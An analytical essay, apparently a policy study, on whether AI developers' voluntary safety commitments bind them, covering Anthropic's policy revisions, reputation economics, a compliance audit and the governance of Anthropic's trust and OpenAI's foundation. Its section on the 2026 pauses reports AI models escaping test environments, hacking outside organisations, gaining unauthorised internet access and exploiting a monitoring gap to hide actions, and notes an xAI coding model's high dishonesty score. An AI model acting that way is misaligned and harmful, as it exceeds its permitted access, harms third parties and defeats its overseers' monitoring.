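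Anthropic has kept revising its safety policy. In April 2026, after questions from readers, it clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it, and said it would strongly consider doing so. Later that month it let the Trust call for outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 cut the group of employees who must see the complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

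Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July. The commitments to delay apply only to models that cross this threshold, so changing its definition can alter when the company has to stop as much as changing the commitments themselves. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. If a year of progress used to be worth a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double the pace would be worth an 81-fold increase. Anthropic decided in July that it would not count as a doubling if AI tools made progress three times as fast as it would otherwise have been, but other sources of progress dried up and the overall pace stayed the same.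 It is trying to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that.

### Would a pause by one company help?

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, have both defended the change this way. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

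A pause by a careful developer can reduce the total risk even if its rivals carry on. Suppose a careful developer adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless one adds four. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from five points to four. The pause makes things worse only if the careful developer had been reducing the careless one's risk by more than one point, for instance through safety research that others copied or by influencing regulation. Anthropic believes it has this kind of influence, but outsiders can't easily check, and a company that makes money by staying at the frontier has an obvious reason to overestimate it.

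When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic gave other reasons that do not depend on its influence. Its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but it could not make a strong case with such inconclusive evidence, and governments moved slowly anyway.

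The requirements at higher levels might also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, says the highest of its security standards is not currently possible to meet and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. The old rules also gave a company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to pause or pay for costly safeguards.

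Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to support it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last of these, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in violation of the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious. A report that the risk is unacceptably high will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway.

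They also worry that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks by then, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They suggest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its competitors did, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. This criticism is persuasive because competition does not explain why Anthropic could not promise a board vote, even if it explains why the company would not promise to stop.

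### Was it a breach?

Zvi Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected that people had relied on the promise. For example, someone might have taken a job at Anthropic or opposed stricter laws because they believed the company would stop when its safeguards fell short.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was an amendment rather than a breach, if the board approved it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic made the change before reaching the levels where it expected the requirements to become unworkable. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to publish a new text before any changes took effect and to record the differences in a change log. It announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, and the log entry is two sentences long, with a link to an explanation. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal of radiological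 and nuclear weapons from the list of risks. These are minor faults at most, and in version 3.0 Anthropic changed the rule to allow publication on the same day.

Anthropic does not seem to have used its power to amend the policy in the way it had led people to expect. It had told readers that most updates would be incremental, and then removed what it had called perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Karnofsky describes the biggest change in version 3.0 as a move away from "implied" commitments to pause, but in 2023 Anthropic had explicitly written "We commit to pause training". Williams and Freund agree that the company gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression.

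In Anthropic's defence, the published policy allowed the board to change it, and from October 2024 it also contained the escape clause. Someone who joined in 2025 therefore had less reason to rely on the pause than someone who joined in 2023. But the 2023 recruit had learned only that a change was possible. Nothing in the policy suggested that ordinary commercial competition might be the reason, and the passage on rivals' models suggested the opposite.

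For people who relied on the promise, the main result of either an amendment or a breach is that the company does not pause. The amendment at least gave them notice. An employee could resign, or a legislator could revive a bill, before Anthropic trained a model that would have required a pause under the old rules. A breach might have stayed secret until after the model was released.

But an amendment also removes grounds for complaint. Anthropic's staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and roughly once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. Staff reports and outside reviews are both based on the current policy. If an employee had learned in March 2026 that Anthropic was training a model without safeguards that only the old policy required, the employee would have had no violation to report.

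### Exceptions and narrow readings

A company can also avoid a requirement by using an exception already in its policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, includes one. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

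These conditions are stricter than the ones in Anthropic's old escape clause. Anthropic could have acted when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold, and it did not promise to stay more protective than that rival. OpenAI's exception also specifies in advance what might release the company from its requirements, which Anthropic's general power to amend did not, but OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold.

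Such exceptions can also spread the effects of one company's carelessness. Suppose several developers require protection of 8 out of 10 and have the same exception as OpenAI. If another company releases a dangerous model with protection of only 3, each of them could drop to 4 without amending or breaching its policy and still be more protective than that company. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each developer would compare the small risk it adds with the danger others had already created.

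xAI reportedly took a third route, narrow interpretation. Its safety framework set a limit of 50% on a test of dishonesty. It released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the ground that the limit did not apply to that model. There is something to be said for the distinction, because people ask a coding tool fewer questions about the world than they ask a general assistant. On the other hand, programmers depend on a coding model to be honest about whether its code works. The safest way to exempt coding models would have been to write the exemption into the framework beforehand. When a company explains the scope of a limit only once a model has exceeded it, outsiders cannot tell whether it is applying its rule or making an exception to it.

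Anthropic has kept a similar power for itself. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would decide what to do where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, and the company would aim to clarify it in the next update. The officer still makes judgment calls about what the policy means. The company can also combine interpretation with amendment, as it did when it replaced the test tasks in 2024. It acted on the reading that did not require an update, and afterwards rewrote the passage so that the question could not come up again.

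When a company amends a published policy, anyone can compare the old and new versions, and some laws now require companies to publish and justify such changes. OpenAI's exception requires a public acknowledgement. But a company that interprets its policy narrowly may not have to announce anything. Outsiders could question xAI's interpretation only because they knew both the limit and the score.

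## Does a promise that nobody can enforce still restrain a company?

A developer that skips its promised audit may never face a lawsuit, but researchers who joined because of the promise can leave, business customers can move to a rival, and a legislature that held off writing a law can write one. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the AI policy writer Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments put a company's reputation at stake, because the company knows that the government and the public are watching. He adds that such commitments can gain legal force indirectly. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do, so a safety practice that some companies adopted voluntarily can count against a company that never adopted it.

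Informal punishment has some advantages over a lawsuit. A researcher can resign without having standing or proving a breach. If the board deletes the word "outside" from the audit term, the developer has a good defence in court, but an engineer who thinks the company has broken its promise can still leave. The developer also can't buy a waiver from thousands of employees and customers as easily as from one insurer.

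Informal promises can also cover conduct that is hard to describe in a contract. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, study relational contracts, which are informal agreements that the parties keep because they value their future relationship. A formal contract needs terms that a court can check later, but a relational contract can depend on things that only the parties can observe, or that would cost too much to specify in advance. Baker and colleagues mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and its main union that still had important gaps, which informal agreements filled. An audit contract would have gaps too. It might require an outside auditor but not cover managers pressing the auditor to hurry, which the developer's staff would know about.

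### When keeping the promise pays

In Baker and colleagues' model, a buyer promises a supplier a bonus for good work. No court can judge the quality of the work, so the buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay the bonus. The supplier would then never trust such a promise from that buyer again. The buyer pays the bonus only if the future relationship is worth more to it than the money it would save by refusing.

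The same reasoning applies to a developer. Let *G* be what it gains by breaking its promise, and let *V* be what being trusted is worth to it each year, compared with what it would earn after breaking the promise. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar it expects in a year's time. A developer that breaks its promise gains *G* now and loses *V* every year from next year on. Today, those losses are worth

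*V* × *d* + *V* × *d*² + *V* × *d*³ + … = *V* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

The promise is self-enforcing, meaning that the developer will keep it without a court, if

*G* ≤ *V* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

Baker and colleagues write the condition with an interest rate *r* and multiply by 1/*r*, which is equivalent when *d* = 1/(1 + *r*). They also add both sides' temptations to break the agreement, whereas here only the developer has a promise to break.

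Suppose again that releasing a model three months early would gain the developer and its investors $100 million, and that being trusted is worth $12 million a year. If *d* is 0.9, the lost trust costs $12 million × 9 = $108 million, so the developer keeps its promise. If *d* is 0.8, the lost trust costs only $12 million × 4 = $48 million, so the developer releases the model. The developer keeps its promise only if *d* is above about 0.89, so one only slightly less patient than the first would break it.

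A race between developers lowers *d*, which depends on how likely a reputation is to keep mattering as well as on interest rates. Baker and colleagues note that the parties in such a model need not live forever, and may "die together at a random date". Suppose the developer values a guaranteed dollar next year at 95 cents. If there is a 5% chance each year that its reputation will stop mattering, *d* is about 0.9. If the chance is 16%, *d* is about 0.8. A developer in a race might fear that a rival will take its customers within a few years, or expect that whoever first automates AI research will get so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's trust. Both give it less reason to protect a reputation that would bring benefits slowly. The race also makes an early release more valuable. If that raises *G* to 200, even the developer with a *d* of 0.9 breaks its promise.

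Competition can also strengthen the promise, because disappointed customers and staff can leave for a rival. How much this helps depends on how good the rivals are. Suppose a trusted developer earns 50 a year and would earn 38 without that trust, so that *V* is 12. If its model is clearly the best available, many customers will keep paying for it anyway, and it might earn 46 without their trust. *V* is then only 4, and the lost trust is worth 36 even when *d* is 0.9. Baker and colleagues find a similar effect in their model, where a tolerable outcome after a broken promise can make a better informal agreement impossible to sustain. Reputation may therefore restrain the leading developer least, although its releases are the most likely to bring new dangers.

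Pressure from employees can win a promise from a company but later be too weak to keep it in force. After employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford, the company later took part in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and employees who protested lost their jobs. Google withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

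The calculation also assumes that everyone will find out about a broken promise. If the chance of that is only 90%, the expected cost of lost trust falls from 108 to about 97, and the developer with a *d* of 0.9 would no longer keep its promise.

### What outsiders can see

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to report publicly on what their models could do. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did.

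In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether 16 companies had kept their promises, using what the companies had published. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording from the original text. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access limited to staff who needed it. A company received a point for each indicator if the researchers found enough evidence in what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

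OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Anthropic scored 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and the average was 53%. Scores were especially poor on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the companies' scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met only two of the three indicators. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

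A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have good security and say little about it, partly because details could help a thief. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did. But secrecy probably does not explain all the zeros. For each security indicator, at least one company published enough to meet it, so the others could have said something without revealing much that would help a thief.

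The points are also weaker evidence than they look. Because Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own disclosures, they could not tell whether a company that described good security practised it. They gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. The average on watermarking was 92%, but half of the companies got full marks automatically because they made no audio or image models.

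It is harder still to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The members include the best-known developers, so the gap would fit the idea that scrutiny makes companies keep their word. But members may also have more staff to write documents, and the commitments suited their business better. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether it changed anything.

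Customers and legislators can reward only what they see. If a developer can get most of the benefit of trust by publishing a good security policy, it gains little more by following the policy. Staff see more of what the company does, but they may have shares in it, and a delay can cost them money too.

### The pauses of 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and four unnamed services. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then restored this access in stages. For two weeks, it also stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

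In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that it had also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, the model it later classed as critical in cyber capabilities, while it strengthened the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the extra security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

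In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and some escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI also halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

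No court ordered OpenAI to pause training, but the company may have feared being sued. A company whose systems OpenAI's models had hacked could sue over the break-in even if OpenAI had never made a safety promise. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of those organisations might have a claim. Pausing helps to prevent further break-ins and would look better in court than carrying on as before.

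OpenAI also had reason to worry about officials. In June it had staggered the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request, and customers needed government clearance to use the model, according to Fortune (2026). By August, American lawmakers were calling for measures against the risks from AI models, and an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office discusses one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. A White House official stressed that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that expects officials to step in may prefer to slow down on its own terms. Its motive is reputational, since it wants officials to trust it, but the motive works only because officials could impose something worse.

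Reputation explains some of OpenAI's behaviour better than fear of lawsuits does. According to the technology site tbreak, its chief executive, Sam Altman, justified the August pause by writing that the company had "always said" it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. He evidently wanted credit for keeping a promise. OpenAI also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and testing that used tools. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would have had a reason to keep this quiet, since a plaintiff could use it. But OpenAI could not have hidden the incident itself, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also had a commercial benefit, because few customers want a model that takes actions they did not authorise.

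Anthropic also had incidents, disclosing in July that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. But its November training delay is a better test of whether reputation restrains a company, because no incident prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models in its own AI research. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Anthropic announced all this 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had new investors to satisfy.

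But Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause in February, so that promise cannot have restrained it in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may have acted from conviction, or to win support for the legislation he was asking for. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he also wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which is another promise that nobody can enforce. The Astra delay is better evidence that a written promise can matter, because OpenAI's safety policy did require stronger safeguards for a critical model, but OpenAI itself decided when those safeguards were good enough.

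The pauses were also fairly short. If a three-month head start is worth 100 and its value is proportional to its length, then 11 days are worth about 12, two weeks about 15 and six weeks about 46. The impatient developer with a *d* of 0.8, which would break its audit promise, has a reputation worth 48 to protect, so it would accept any one of these delays. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether a company would wait three months or longer, especially with a rival about to launch.

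Outsiders know about the pauses mainly because the companies announced them. Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release". METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, learned more from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified this.

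In August, while it was slowing down, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor their most advanced models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI was already paying for such monitoring, so it had a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. It would have had less need for a law if it had expected them to do so to protect their reputations.

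## Who can waive the governance terms of Anthropic and OpenAI?

Anthropic's trustees elect most of the company's directors, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors. A chief executive who changes his mind about safety cannot cancel either power alone, though he could drop a promise that only his reputation protects. Several people acting together can cancel either power, and at both companies the chief executive would have a vote.

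### The trust that Anthropic designed

Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Its trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic keep the balance required of a public benefit corporation.

John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T. At first these shares let them elect one of the company's five directors, later two, and eventually three. The steps depended on how much time had passed and how much money the company had raised. The website AI Lab Watch obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware, and its post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*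 quotes one milestone of $6 billion. Anthropic had raised more than twice that by November 2024. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would elect a majority within four years in any event.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term. The trustees can ask the company for information and resources, but it may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions, but the notice does not give them a veto.

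A trust holding a special class of shares would normally be hard to remove. Under Delaware's corporation statute, a charter amendment must be approved by the board and then by the holders of a majority of the voting stock. If the amendment would take away one class's special rights, that class ordinarily gets a separate vote. The trustees are the only holders of Class T shares, so under that rule they could have blocked any attempt to take away their right to elect directors.

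Anthropic did not want them to have an absolute veto. It regarded the trust as an experiment and thought it might need to correct mistakes in the design. According to the three lawyers, the company therefore set up three ways to make changes that would materially alter the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
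- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The time limit on the second route makes sense because once the trustees can choose most of the board, requiring the board's agreement puts little check on them. Anthropic called the third route a failsafe. The supermajority it requires would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

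The trust also needed someone to enforce it, since it has no beneficiaries. Delaware's statute on purpose trusts allows the trust agreement to name enforcers. Anthropic's agreement names the company itself, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Neither is likely to sue the trustees for neglecting safety. The company acts through its board, so directors chosen by the trustees would have to decide to sue those trustees. Long-term stockholders are more independent, but most gain when a model comes out early. The trustees' duty includes balancing the stockholders' financial interests, so stockholders could also sue them for being too strict, and would have more reason to do that than to sue over neglected safety.

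### How large a supermajority?

Anthropic did not say in 2023 what share of stockholder votes it would take to overrule the trustees. An AI Lab Watch post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, criticized the company for not showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Whether the trust is powerless depends mostly on that threshold. At 51%, the trustees would be little more than advisers, while at 99%, almost any investor could block an attempt to overrule them.

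The certificate, as quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, gave stockholders two ways to meet the requirement. The first required agreement from three groups: holders of a set proportion of the founders' voting common stock, at least half of the Series A preferred stock, and at least 75% of the voting power of the other preferred stock. (Preferred stock is what venture investors usually buy, and Series A was an early funding round.) The second required agreement from holders of 85% of all general voting power, excluding the trust's shares. Non-voting preferred stock did not count in either case.

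Suppose the founders had 30 votes, the Series A investors 10, later investors 40, and employees and everyone else 20. Supporters of the first route would need only 65 votes (30 + 5 + 30), even if every founder had to agree, while supporters of the second would need 85. The employees and others could block the second route with their 20 votes but would have no say in the first. The Series A investors could block the first route but not the second, because the remaining 90 votes would be enough to pass it. Only the founders and the later investors could each block both routes without help, so the trustees would be safe as long as the founders wanted to keep the trust.

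These may not have been the failsafe thresholds. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* calls Anthropic's public description "odd and misleading" if it refers to this passage, and suggests that it may instead refer to the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Investors seem to have kept some such power until shortly before the company went public. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper about mission guardians, people or bodies with the power to put a company's mission before its investors' wishes. The paper considers Anthropic a better model than OpenAI. According to Fortune, the key difference between them is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

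### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Companies usually convert their preferred stock into common stock when they go public, and Anthropic had five classes of common stock after its offering, as described in its *Form S-1* (2026). A formula that counted the votes of Series A and other preferred stock separately was therefore very likely changed or dropped.

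| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote a share and at most 49.9% of the total |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
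| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the directors who make up a majority of the board |

Under the new structure, the trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic defines these directors as a majority of the authorised seats, so the board should not be able to dilute the trust's influence by adding seats. If the board grew to nine, the trust would need five. Class T also has no expiry date.

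The trustees cannot set strategy or dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him. If the trustees objected to a safety policy change like the one in February 2026, they could replace the directors who had approved it, and the new directors could vote to reverse it. If the trustees do nothing, they have in effect accepted the change, although nobody asked for their consent.

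The co-founders control the other three seats through Founder LLC, which holds the single Class F share. They decide by majority how to vote the share, with one vote each, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the general vote. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article based on the final prospectus, adds that some decisions require a larger majority. If the founders cannot reach the required majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A voters, so the investors decide the outcome. For example, if one founder had left and the other six were divided three against three, a 60–40 vote among Class A holders would produce a 60–40 result overall.

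Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to Libnanews, the company takes the share back, without payment, after a further 450 days, so the change would take about a year and a half. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. They could not replace all of those directors at once, because the board would then be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

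### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that they can. If he is right, employees have taken over the investors' part in the failsafe.

Other accounts of the filing are consistent with this but don't settle it. Anthropic does not say on the first page of the S-1 what the "limited matters" for Class E are. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes them as "specified protections", also without listing them. Libnanews reports that Class T has its own conditions for amendment, but not what they are. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the final prospectus lets founders and employees overrule the trust, how many employees would have to agree, whether they could abolish the trust's powers or only alter some of them, and whether the old supermajority rule is gone.

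The investors have probably lost their power to act alone, though. Class A holders together have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot reach any supermajority of it without the founders. If Anthropic had kept the 85% threshold and applied it to the general vote, the founders would have 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A, or about 70% of the Class A votes. A separate vote for Class A would change this, but Anthropic warns these investors that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any matter put to stockholders.

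Any change to the trust probably needs the founders' consent while Class F stock exists. They control the stockholders' side of any agreement with the trustees, and on Mowshowitz's reading they are also half of the coalition that can act without the trustees. This protects the trust from an investor revolt, but much less from the founders, who include the chief executive and the president, two of the people the trustees are supposed to hold to account.

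The founders stand to gain financially from an early release and would lose no money by removing trustees who opposed one. Each has roughly 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, and would still have around $4 billion after giving away the 80% of their equity they have pledged. They also set up the trust, and may well refuse to undermine it even when that costs them money. But outsiders have little beyond the founders' own promise to rely on, because the commitment lasts only as long as the founders support it.

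The employees' vote could add some protection, because it means persuading many people instead of seven. A company would find it awkward to campaign openly among its staff for the removal of its own safety trustees. But many employees also own shares, and the founders run the company they work for. If employees lose their vote when they resign, those who feel most strongly about safety might give up their votes by leaving in protest.

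Anthropic has planned for a time when the trust no longer holds its shares. These provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the filing, as reported by The Standard. Even if the Class T share passed to someone who wasn't bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but the new holder would choose most of the directors.

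The trust's membership can also change while its legal powers stay the same. The five original trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre on AI alignment. Only one of the five, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, still serves. The other trustees listed in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If so, it might consent more readily to a weaker safety policy, and nobody would have to amend the governance terms.

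### Giving up public benefit status

Besides changing the trust, Anthropic could give up its status as a public benefit corporation and become an ordinary company. Until 2020, Delaware required the holders of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock to approve this. The state then repealed that requirement, so the ordinary rule for amending a charter now applies. The board must approve the change, followed by the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold.

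Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the vote, so under the new rule they could carry the stockholder vote by themselves. The old rule required 66.7%, so they would also have needed about a third of the Class A votes.

The founders would still need four of the board's seven votes. They elect three directors, so they would need to win over only one of the trust's four. The trustees could remove that director if they found out in time. This assumes that the charter sets no stricter rule. Founder LLC may also require more than four founders to agree to such a change, and the "specified protections" on which employees vote may include the company's public purpose. If Anthropic has no such safeguard, the trust's board majority offers less protection than it appears to, because it can block a change only while all four of its directors oppose it.

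Losing public benefit corporation status would remove the directors' legal duty to balance profit with the public benefit. The trust would still exist, but the directors it elected would find it harder to convince stockholders that an expensive delay was justified.

### How OpenAI's board gave way in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit had stronger formal control over its company than Anthropic's trustees have over theirs. Before the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit's board governed the for-profit company, and investors did not elect any of its members. The board could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

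On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many of the employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, which was unlikely to go ahead if OpenAI collapsed. Within five days, the directors had agreed to Altman's return, and only one of the four who had voted against him kept a seat.

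This was a renegotiation without any legal amendment. Neither the investors nor the employees had a right to vote on the chief executive, before or afterwards. The board's formal powers stayed the same throughout the week, but how much it could achieve by using them changed.

Suppose the directors valued OpenAI at 10 under a new chief executive and at 4 under Altman. No one could lawfully pay them to change their minds, so the reasoning about incorruptible holders implies that they should have stood firm. But if nearly all the employees left, OpenAI under a new chief executive might be worth only 1, and the directors would then prefer Altman's return at 4. The threat to leave could change their decision by making the existing arrangement worse, even if it made Altman's return no more attractive. People with no formal say in a commitment can therefore force a change in it if its guardians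 need their cooperation.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety commitments than many people have assumed. According to OpenAI's summary of an outside law firm's review, the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained their decision poorly, which made it easier for employees to side against them. A board that dismissed a chief executive for releasing a dangerous model, and published the evidence, might have kept more of its staff. Still, those employees would have had the same money at stake and the same offer from Microsoft.

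Anthropic's trustees could face a similar threat if directors they had elected dismissed Dario Amodei. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could join the founders in voting to overrule the trust, without needing to threaten to leave. A vote would have the advantage of keeping the company intact during the dispute, but it would also make the trustees easier to defeat.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has to agree to

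The OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors and remove them at any time. Changing the company's stated mission or waiving the safety committee's right of approval also requires the Foundation's consent. In the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation received about 26% of the company's shares and Microsoft received about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest.

On paper, nobody can weaken these protections without the foundation's consent. Investors could not take away its right to choose directors by outvoting it, because it would ordinarily get a separate vote on an amendment that removed its special rights. The board, which the foundation appoints, would also have to propose the amendment. Anthropic's trustees may have no such veto, if the founders and employees can overrule them.

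But the foundation's directors choose their own successors, and nearly all of them, including Altman, also sit on OpenAI Group's board. So the same few people would decide both whether the company asks for a waiver and whether the foundation grants it. In the survival condition's terms, the foundation's performance interest is whatever these directors think the mission would lose. Giving the foundation more rights over the company would not help much while the boards overlap so heavily.

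The table below lists the consents each change would require and the smallest likely coalition. It leaves out the conditions in OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general.

| Term | Whose consent a change needs | Who could make the change together |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the trust's right to elect most directors | Under the 2023 design, the trustees and stockholders, or a supermajority of stockholders; the rule since the offering is unconfirmed | The founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's reading; the founders and trustees, if that route survives |
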